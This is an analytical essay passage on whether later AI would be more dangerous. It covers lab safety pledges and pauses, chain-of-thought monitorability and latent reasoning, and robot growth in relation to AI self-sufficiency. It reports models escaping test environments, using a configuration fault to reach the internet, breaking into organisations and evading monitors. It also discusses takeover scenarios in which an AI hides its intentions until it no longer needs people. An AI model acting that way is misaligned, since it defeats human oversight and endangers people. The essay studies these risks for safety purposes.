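The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest grades in the winter 2025 edition. By the following summer, Zhipu and Alibaba were ahead of xAI and Mistral. The reviewers credited Zhipu with some safety research and thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. However, none of the three Chinese developers has published a safety framework, and the institute attributes their grades mostly to Chinese regulation. It criticises all three for "complete passivity"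 in leaving the most extreme dangers to the government. If one of them took the lead, its conduct would probably depend more on what Beijing required than on its managers' fears.

### Broken pledges and real pauses

Anthropic has the best grades, but in February 2026 it weakened its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause on its own if the dangers got ahead of its safeguards. Under version 3.0 it will only consider a pause, and its decision may depend on its competitors. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that started to weaken before governments had built a durable replacement.

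Commercial pressure may therefore be making today's leaders less careful even though nobody has overtaken them. Karpf thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable, and that regulation changes which direction that is. Sincere founders wouldn't prevent this. His view weakens the argument about turnover, because if the present leaders lose their caution anyway, replacing them matters less. But it doesn't make waiting safer, because if each year of competition makes companies less cautious, later AI is more dangerous even if Anthropic is still in front.

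The companies' actions in the following months suggest the opposite. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). After a research model in training used a configuration fault to get limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. But there was no general halt to releases, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some newer models are harder to control and may never reach the public.

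On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Smaller experiments continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following.

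In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and then in November it held back its next model. Whether a company has made a written pledge therefore seems to be a poor guide to how cautiously it will behave.

Other companies have mostly responded with statements rather than action. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would limit misuse but do little about loss of control inside the company that runs it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time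 under terms that everyone could verify. Anthropic did not require these conditions for its six-week delay.

### What a pause shows about motives

A company may pause because its leaders fear a catastrophe, or because they fear lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity. A pause is evidence that a company cares about safety only to the extent that careful companies are more likely to pause than careless ones.

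Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. After its agents break into another company's systems, a careful company would pause 90 percent of the time, and a careless one, worried about lawsuits, 60 percent. A pause should therefore raise our confidence that the company is careful from 50 percent to only 60. If there has been no incident, perhaps 30 percent of careful companies would delay an important model, but only 5 percent of careless ones would. A delay should then raise our confidence from 50 percent to about 86. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its intentions than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's.

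Even so, caution can be good for business. Fudan University's AI governance centre noted in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that in June Anthropic had called for an industry-wide slowdown, days after reportedly filing to go public. The company raised $81 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading doesn't show why people bought the shares, but there is no sign that investors punished Anthropic for slowing down.

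For the argument about timelines, it doesn't matter whether a company is careful on principle or for the sake of its share price, as long as investors keep rewarding caution. The motive would matter if safety ever required a company to give up first place. When leads are only a few months, a six-week pause is a real sacrifice, but a company can usually survive it. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what any company would do if the safety work needed a year.

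### Laws and public concern

Later leaders may also have less choice about how careful to be. Amodei says only legislation can make the whole industry comply. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run, accept mandatory testing, and let independent evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that had become too capable for their safeguards. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has its own rules. If AI arrives in 2040, its leading developers will probably face more rules than today's do.

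But rules may not make reluctant companies careful. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't get around if they wanted to. He says outside evaluators haven't received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Mistral finished last in the safety index even though Europe leads in regulation. Laws can also get weaker. In 2025, some politicians in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI and offered no federal rules in return.

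Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every regulation. Liability should make any company more careful about accidents it can afford to pay for. It deters catastrophes much less, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for only a twentieth of it, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Governments therefore have to prevent the largest dangers in advance. The safety of a Chinese developer that follows the state's instructions might depend heavily on how cautious its government is.

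Public concern may also push later leaders to care about safety. It grew quickly in 2026 after AI systems broke into real organisations. A longer wait leaves time for more incidents like these, which could add to the concern, though people might instead get used to them.

Concern for safety can also spread through hiring. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice mainly to get hired. His larger objection is that Anthropic sets its example by racing towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to race too. He thinks a company in second place could set the same example.

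### Why losing influence isn't the same as losing safety

Forethought argues that the AI safety community, the researchers and organisations that work specifically on these dangers, will have more influence if AI arrives soon. Many of them work for or with the leading companies, so developers would be fairly likely to adopt their methods and listen to their less popular concerns, such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. Forethought expects this influence to shrink as more people enter the field, and to shrink further if a government takes over or the lead passes to China. People who can reach a company's chief executive today may not have access to the officials who run a national project.

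The community would probably also be larger by then. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 between 2027 and 2035. If each researcher had only a third as much influence on the leading projects, the community's total influence would fall by about 30 percent at the slower growth rate and double at the faster one.

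But influence is only the difference that one group makes. Suppose that, if AI arrives early, the risk is 30 percent without the community's work and 25 percent with it. If AI arrives late, the risk is 15 percent without that work and 14 percent with it, because governments and companies have taken most of the useful precautions themselves. The community reduces the risk five times as much in the early case, yet the late case is much safer. The size of the reduction in each case is useful for deciding where to work, but someone asking whether late AI is more dangerous should compare 25 percent with 14 percent.

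Forethought expects the community to lose influence on longer timelines, but still thinks an AI takeover is probably less likely, partly because more people would work on the problem and more knowledge would accumulate. It also thinks takeoff is likely to be slower if AI is late because it is hard to build. Longer timelines also make it more worthwhile, in Forethought's view, to help build a community of safety researchers in China, which would take many years and would matter most if China led.

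## Losing a comparatively readable kind of AI

A developer in 2040 might care as much about safety as Anthropic does now and still have a harder job, because people might be unable to read its AI's reasoning. Today's leading systems are language models. Developers train them on human text and then refine them, and the finished models write out much of their reasoning in words, so people can to some extent read and check what they are doing and why. People may lose this legibility if advanced AI arrives after another paradigm has replaced language models.

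### What human text and written reasoning contribute

To predict human writing well, a network has to learn a great deal about what people want and how they judge one another. Later training then mostly has to get the model to act on values it already represents. Forethought contrasts this with an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. That AI's training would contain almost nothing about human values, so getting it to understand and adopt them looks much harder. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to doubt its own view that longer timelines make an AI takeover less likely. Still, a model could understand people's values without sharing them.

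Imitation may also limit what a model becomes. The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that a model that learns only to produce a plausible next word is under little pressure to surpass human ability, plan far ahead or deceive strategically. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, is said to remove these limits when it rewards solving hard problems. The post excludes the milder kind used to make chatbots helpful and polite, since it adds little capability.

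The other advantage is that language models have to write things down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning for each token it produces, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose a token, an ordinary language model passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. If the problem needs more steps than the stack allows, the model writes down an intermediate result, feeds it back in at the first layer and continues. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought.

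Suppose a model has 100 layers that can each do one calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 calculations that each depend on the one before. The model needs at least ten passes through its layers, so it has to write at least nine notes before the answer. If its designers let it make all ten passes before writing anything, it could write only the answer.

The limit on depth forces a model to write something, but the words may not reflect its real reasoning. One commenter on the post about reinforcement learning described the notes as a projection of a process that is as hidden as ever. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is sufficiently difficult. Planning to take over the world would presumably be hard enough to require written reasoning, at least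 for a model with limited depth.

In 2025, 41 researchers, many of them from competing companies, endorsed monitoring a model's written reasoning as a safety method. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call written reasoning a unique opportunity to catch an AI that intends to misbehave. They also say that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, so developers should consider how their design decisions affect it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what it would take to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on this monitoring. The most advanced AIs would have to "keep looking like LLMs", and developers would have to show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe using only reasoning it doesn't write down.

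A system can have one of the two advantages without the other.

| Kind of AI | What shapes its behaviour | What people can read of its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained almost entirely on text | Imitation of people | Most long reasoning |
| Language model with heavy reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reward for results | Most long reasoning, though the words may be less reliable |
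| Language model that reasons in internal states | Imitation, then reward for results | The answer and perhaps a few notes |
| System trained from scratch by reward | Reward for results | Nothing, unless its designers add a way to read it |

People disagree about the second row. One commenter argued that, at any given level of ability, a weak network that reasons at length in words is safer than a powerful one that doesn't need to write out its reasoning, even if the weak one has had a lot of reinforcement learning. The post's author replied that the level of ability shouldn't be taken as given, because the first priority is to keep it below a dangerous level.

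### Why late AI might be another kind of AI

If language models were going to reach human-level research ability easily, they would probably do so soon. The longer that takes, the more likely it is that they lack something important and that another design gets there first. Steven Byrnes holds a strong version of this view and expects a far more efficient, brain-like design to cause a sudden takeoff. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he predicted that language models would stop improving before they could transform the world. He added in June 2026 that he regretted the word "plateau", because language models could keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more. He compared them to chess programs, which get stronger with every version but which nobody expects to take over the world.

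Byrnes also wrote that he would be slightly less worried about AI if he believed language models were enough. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first, future AI will scheme against people and pursue its goals without caring whether even its programmers survive. He gives some weight to Claude's apparent niceness, but expects future AI to be of a different type.

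Part of the difference is where behaviour comes from. Byrnes regarded reinforcement learning as a finishing step in the chatbots of 2023, but he thinks it is central to how brains work. Designers of a brain-like AI would therefore depend much more on choosing the right reward. That is hard because, for example, a reward for keeping users satisfied also rewards deceiving them whenever the deception works. Such an AI need not be callous, since humans also learn partly from reward and many of them are kind, but nobody knows how to build in whatever makes people kind. Byrnes's argument is also the sort of untested theory that Belrose distrusts, because nobody has built the kind of AI it describes.

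A less drastic change could also make AI hard to read: a model could pass its internal states forward instead of turning them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese". It can let a model keep far more of its work, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits. A commenter under the reinforcement-learning post mentioned a Meta study that moved part of a model's thinking into its internal states so that the model needed fewer steps.

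One form of latent reasoning is the looped transformer, or recurrent depth, which passes information through some of its layers several times before writing a token. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The loops alone can't explain the saving, since going through 100 layers twice takes about as much calculation as going through 200 once. But a looped model needs less memory, and it may also write out less of its reasoning. Kahn adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to distil. Companies that have accused Chinese developers of copying their models therefore have a second commercial reason to prefer designs that people can't read.

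### How limits on training could change the design

Governments might unintentionally push developers towards less readable AI. Byrnes thought in 2023 that a pause on very large training runs would probably be good if advanced AI turned out to be a bigger language model, but probably counterproductive if it was something quite different. He guesses that developers trade off scale against new ideas, so limiting scale would speed up progress on ideas. He thinks only ideas are missing, so a cap that stopped the largest language models would not slow research on the right design.

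Instead of a cap, Byrnes asks researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He admits this wouldn't gain much time.

The steering effect depends on whether researchers can make progress without large experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues' results on small models give some reason to doubt that they can. A cap could even make language models easier to read. Inc. Russia reports that, in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model that wrote much less. The small model was easier to monitor but took more computing power to run. A company that can't train a larger model might be willing to use the extra computing power and let a smaller one reason at length.

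This only works if computing power for running models stays plentiful. A chip shortage, or a limit on all AI computing, would make every written token more expensive and favor designs that write fewer. Even under a cap on training alone, a company might loop a small model instead of letting it write more. A government could forbid that only with a precise rule about how much thinking a model may do between written steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that political will wouldn't be enough without "thoughtful technical specifications".

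### What happened to written reasoning in 2026

In March 2026, language models seemed likely to stay readable for a while. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities had tested whether models could follow instructions about how to word their reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can reword its reasoning on request might also reword it to mislead a monitor. More than 13 models scored between 0.1 and 36.1 percent, most of them below 10, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The same models scored 38 to 69 percent when the instructions were about their final answers.

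By September, OpenAI's models had become much better at following such instructions. In OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed them 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is less likely to mention incriminating information in its notes, and it sometimes succeeded in getting past OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to.

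OpenAI notes that most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better than Sol overall, with about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But people are less likely to notice misbehaviour by a model that is harder to monitor, so part of that improvement might not be real.

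Astra can also reason better without writing out a chain of thought. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. At that ratio, if Fable completed a task 10 percent of the time, Astra would complete it about 49 percent of the time.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the design. OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had led one of the investigations into the attack on Hugging Face, and that investigation relied heavily on what the agents had written. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which suggests that Astra still has to write down a good deal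 of its reasoning on hard problems. Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds calculation between tokens, as a larger ordinary model does.

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI at the time. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, he attributed the decline to greater intelligence and not to the architecture. But he was deeply worried about it and said that monitoring written reasoning had "no good substitute now". OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October. They suspect they were dismissed for campaigning to keep AI readable, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

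In November, the company published a fuller analysis, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found two sources of trouble:

- Models that predict text better before refinement can do more reasoning without notes, and some changes of architecture have the same effect.
- Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its notes.

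The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. This supports both explanations of Astra, since better prediction and design changes each contribute. It also complicates the March result, in which one kind of reinforcement learning cut models' control over their notes by more than a factor of ten, so the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on how developers use it.

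Both of the study's measures are imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at getting past monitors. The evidence for a decline is strong, but nobody knows how close AI is to the point where reading its notes stops being useful.

### Whether AI that arrives soon would be readable

The argument for speed compares readable language models now with unreadable AI later, but OpenAI's evidence makes the readability of near-term models doubtful. Language models that could automate AI research in 2027 would be more capable than Astra and probably harder to read. A short timeline is better at preserving language models' other advantage, which is that they learn from human text, as even heavily looped ones do. But reinforcement learning may weaken that advantage too, if it shapes more and more of what models do.

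The second half of the comparison assumes that a new paradigm is a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which is aimed at people who think AI must be distant because language models aren't enough. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. A version that fits his figures gives the chance of a successor within *t* years as

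*t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old. A rule that estimates the wait for the next advance from the age of the last one gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests because there are many more AI researchers now. Companies could also scale up a new method quickly because they already have the chips.

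The result depends heavily on which advance is treated as the start of the current paradigm. If the start is 2024, when models began to write long chains of thought, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of a successor within eight months. Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that companies won't risk an unfamiliar design while language models keep improving, and that if improvement stops, they will try the proposals they already have. He expects the successor to start where language models stop and to progress at about the same rate. On this view, an important change of paradigm might barely affect when advanced AI arrives.

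An invented example shows how much this could matter for an unforced delay. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if language models get to advanced AI first and 25 percent if another paradigm does, and that the formula, with *a* = 9, gives the chance that another paradigm gets there first. (This probably overstates that chance, because the new design also has to catch up.) The overall risk is 16.8 percent if advanced AI arrives in two years and 20.3 percent if it arrives in ten. The eight extra years add about 3.5 points, but using them to cut both risks by 17 percent would cancel out the increase. If language models lose half of their safety advantage before they get to advanced AI, their risk is 20 percent, and the later date adds only 1.7 points.

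Language models that automate AI research might also design their own successor within months. If that successor were less readable, AI would soon become less readable even if it arrived early. People would at least have language models to help them supervise the successor. Forethought says the most viable ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones, help train them and protect important systems from them. It expects these methods to work less well when capabilities rise quickly.

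That help would still be available if a new paradigm arrived in 2040, and people would have had more than a decade to learn which language models to trust and for what. But a very different and much stronger AI might be hard for those models to follow, especially if it improved suddenly.

More time might also produce other ways to read AI. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity rather than its notes. Understanding AI says this research has yielded valuable insights but few practical ways to supervise a model. OpenAI has begun to use some of it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for suspicious patterns inside the company's models. Ten more years of this work could make latent reasoning much less worrying. But researchers would be developing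 their tools on language models, and some of the tools might not work on a new design invented late in that decade.

An imposed delay changes the argument more than any of these points, because language models need not have stalled and governments could make legibility a condition of further progress. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed want companies to stop making changes that reduce legibility for as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit", but it hasn't defined the limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company checks, during training and again before release, how easy its models are to monitor.

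A company would find it hard to keep such a promise alone. If an unreadable design needs half as much computing power for the same result, and computing power doubles every six months as in Gan's model, a company that refuses to use the design falls six months behind. If the design needs a tenth as much, the company falls 20 months behind. With leads of only a few months, even a six-month delay could push a leader out of first place. Kokotajlo gave Pachocki a similar warning, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. An agreement that bound every serious competitor would remove most of the pressure to use such designs, provided that inspectors could tell how much reasoning a model did without writing it down.

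## A world with more robots and automated systems

An AI whose reasoning nobody could read would still need people to keep its chips running. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop for lack of fuel or repairs, and data centres would shut down once their backup generators ran dry. An AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goals would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone yet. Robots and automated systems could remove that reason, and the world will probably have far more of them in 2038 than in 2028.

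### What an AI would need to manage without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems with enough machinery that they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her post on Planned Obsolescence goes through the work they would have to take over:

1. They would have to keep existing computers running, which means maintaining the power supply, the buildings and the chips.
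2. To grow, they would have to make more computers. They could fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their software, but only up to a point. After that they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations.
3. To last for centuries, they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

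An AI would need robots as well as intelligence to do all this. If people still repaired the power stations, even a brilliant AI might have no robots there to take over when the people died. Cotra expects AI to have the robots soon after it has the intelligence, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

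In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might no longer need humans. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot that moves well still isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

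Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip factories would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where automation would be less profitable, and she relies on general-purpose robots for those.

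An AI may also not need to be fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She finds it plausible that this could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. An AI could then get by with a small group of people who had defected or been coerced. Lee doesn't believe the number could fall that low, because the awkward last 1 percent of each job is spread all over the world. If a robot gets stuck at a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there to free it.

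### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, and IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. IFR also reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

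Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement. An AI that took control of one could not send it to repair a power line. People also still greatly outnumber these robots. Western Europe had the highest robot density of the three regions compared in IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, with 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, or about one for every 37.

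Humanoid robots are more relevant because they could, in principle, do many of the remaining jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. In its first separate count of humanoids, the IFR found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026).

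Shipments then grew several-fold, though the exact number is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites an estimate of 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry body's figure of over 40,000 from China alone.

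Few of these machines do useful work. IDC found that 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research, education, shows and government centres that collect training data, down from 83.8 percent in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). By Counterpoint Research's figures, manufacturing and logistics took 18 percent, or about 4,000 robots. Carmakers, among the most important early users, typically try out a few robots at a time in a factory, and sometimes dozens.

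Forecasters expect shipments of humanoid robots to grow. In April, IDC (2026) predicted shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and by September it had raised the figure to over 750,000. Bank of America expects shipments to nearly double every year, from about 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.

Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots as a replacement for human workers. If that growth continued, with manufacturers shipping 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubling their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in roughly 2036, provided that no robot wore out. If each robot lasted a year, 100 million would be working at once in 2037, only a year later. If each lasted a week, that wouldn't happen until 2043, when factories would have to build over 5 billion robots a year just to replace the broken ones. Robots as short-lived as Lee's example with the bad elbow would probably never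 reach 100 million. Any industry would also find it hard to keep doubling its output for ten years, and 100 million robots would not necessarily be able to run a chip factory.

AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* objects to the picture of humanoids replacing people on the factory floor, arguing that machines can make more machines without looking like us. If that is right, counting humanoids is a poor way to track the danger, and it would be better to map every step in the production of chips and power, as Cotra suggests, and record how many people each step still needs. Nobody seems to have done this. Lee, by contrast, would watch humanoids closely, because he expects specialised machines to keep needing a person nearby for whatever they can't do.

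### Weapons, office work and power grids

People can refuse to fight as well as withhold physical labour. A ruler who wants to hold a country by force needs soldiers who will obey, and so would an AI. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would reduce that need, but they wouldn't make AI any better at physical work such as repairing a power station.

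No one counts autonomous weapons the way the IFR counts robots, partly because armies disagree about what qualifies. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, when it produced nearly 2 million drones. Much of this guidance only steers the drone over the last stretch, after a person has picked the target. These drones also need people to charge, arm and launch them, so in 2024 an army of them would still have depended on willing humans. The number of these drones could grow much faster than the number of humanoid robots, because small drones are cheap and armies at war buy whatever works.

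In offices, AI agents could take over the decisions that direct physical work, such as what to order and where to send it. McKinsey's 2025 survey found that 23 percent of organisations were expanding their use of agents in at least one part of the business and another 39 percent were experimenting with them. Those shares have probably risen since, but using an agent somewhere in a company is very different from letting agents run it.

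An AI that already manages a power grid or a port wouldn't have to break in, and its orders there wouldn't seem odd. It would still need crews to replace a burnt-out transformer. The danger is greater if the operator has dismissed the people who could run the system by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored the supply within hours. Without those engineers, the outage might have lasted much longer.

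### If robots could build robots

All these figures describe growth at the pace of human industry. Forethought's post *The industrial explosion* considers what would happen if AI did the thinking and robots increasingly built more robots. It describes three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work, and AI tells them how to do it better. This might increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
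- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the people. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, such factories could double in number about once a year.
- **Very small machines.** Machines that build things almost atom by atom might eventually double in days or weeks, as some living things do.

Growth could speed up because factories get better at making a product as they make more of it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week and how natural resources would limit growth. They also consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race. That possibility would add to the worries about China, which already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

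The doubling time largely determines how much difference a late arrival makes. In the example with yearly doubling, there would be about 350,000 humanoids at the end of 2028 and 410 million at the end of 2038. An AI that arrived in 2038 would have enough bodies at once, if they were any good. An AI that arrived in 2028 would have to wait for

time = doubling time × log₂(100 million / 350,000)

which is about 8.2 doublings.

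| Doubling time once AI directs production | Wait for 100 million robots, starting from 350,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.2 years |
| 1 month | 8.2 months |
| 1 week | 8.2 weeks |

If the number of robots doubles once a year, people would keep their bargaining power for much of a decade after AI arrived, and could use it to shut down an AI that misbehaved. If it doubles every week, the shortage of robots in 2028 would protect people for about two months, so ten extra years of robot building would hardly matter.

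The first row may be too reassuring even if weekly doubling is unrealistic. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and a government in a hurry could convert their factories to make robots. One reader of *The industrial explosion* thought that an AI might skip metal robots and breed biological ones. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days and don't depend on a worldwide supply chain. Nobody knows how to build biological robots. Cotra thinks a very intelligent AI might work out how by having people and robots do laboratory work for it, while Lee guesses that such a different technology would take decades to develop. If an AI could do what Cotra describes, the existing stock of machines would matter very little.

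### Whether the missing robots would stop an AI

People might also supply the labour willingly. Rodriguez, introducing the podcast about Plan A, imagines superintelligent AI controlling today's best robots from a data centre, or coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Whoever built a robot economy first would gain enormous economic and military power, so governments would have a strong incentive to help. An AI could present this as ordinary economic growth until it no longer needed people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would have the advantage if they worked together.

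This makes AI's present dependence on people a fairly weak defence against an AI that is patient and hides its intentions, but a better one against an AI that people catch early. Workers who learn that an AI has turned on them can refuse to repair its power supply. They are hard to replace while the AI needs tens of millions of them, but their refusal is easier to overcome once it needs only a few thousand.

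More years with automation could also make people better at handling it. Governments might require manual controls on power grids, physical off-switches on robots and separate software for each fleet, so that no single AI could take over all of them. Accidents with weak robots would show where such precautions were missing, much as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 exposed faults in test environments. But manual skills fade without practice, and a company could easily decide to cut its backup crews after ten years without an emergency, so a safe record could leave a country more exposed than a few frightening failures would.

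### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI planning it. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, and companies depend on them for labour. Voting and consumer choice also push these institutions to serve people, but the paper argues that they work less well when the institutions no longer need human participation.

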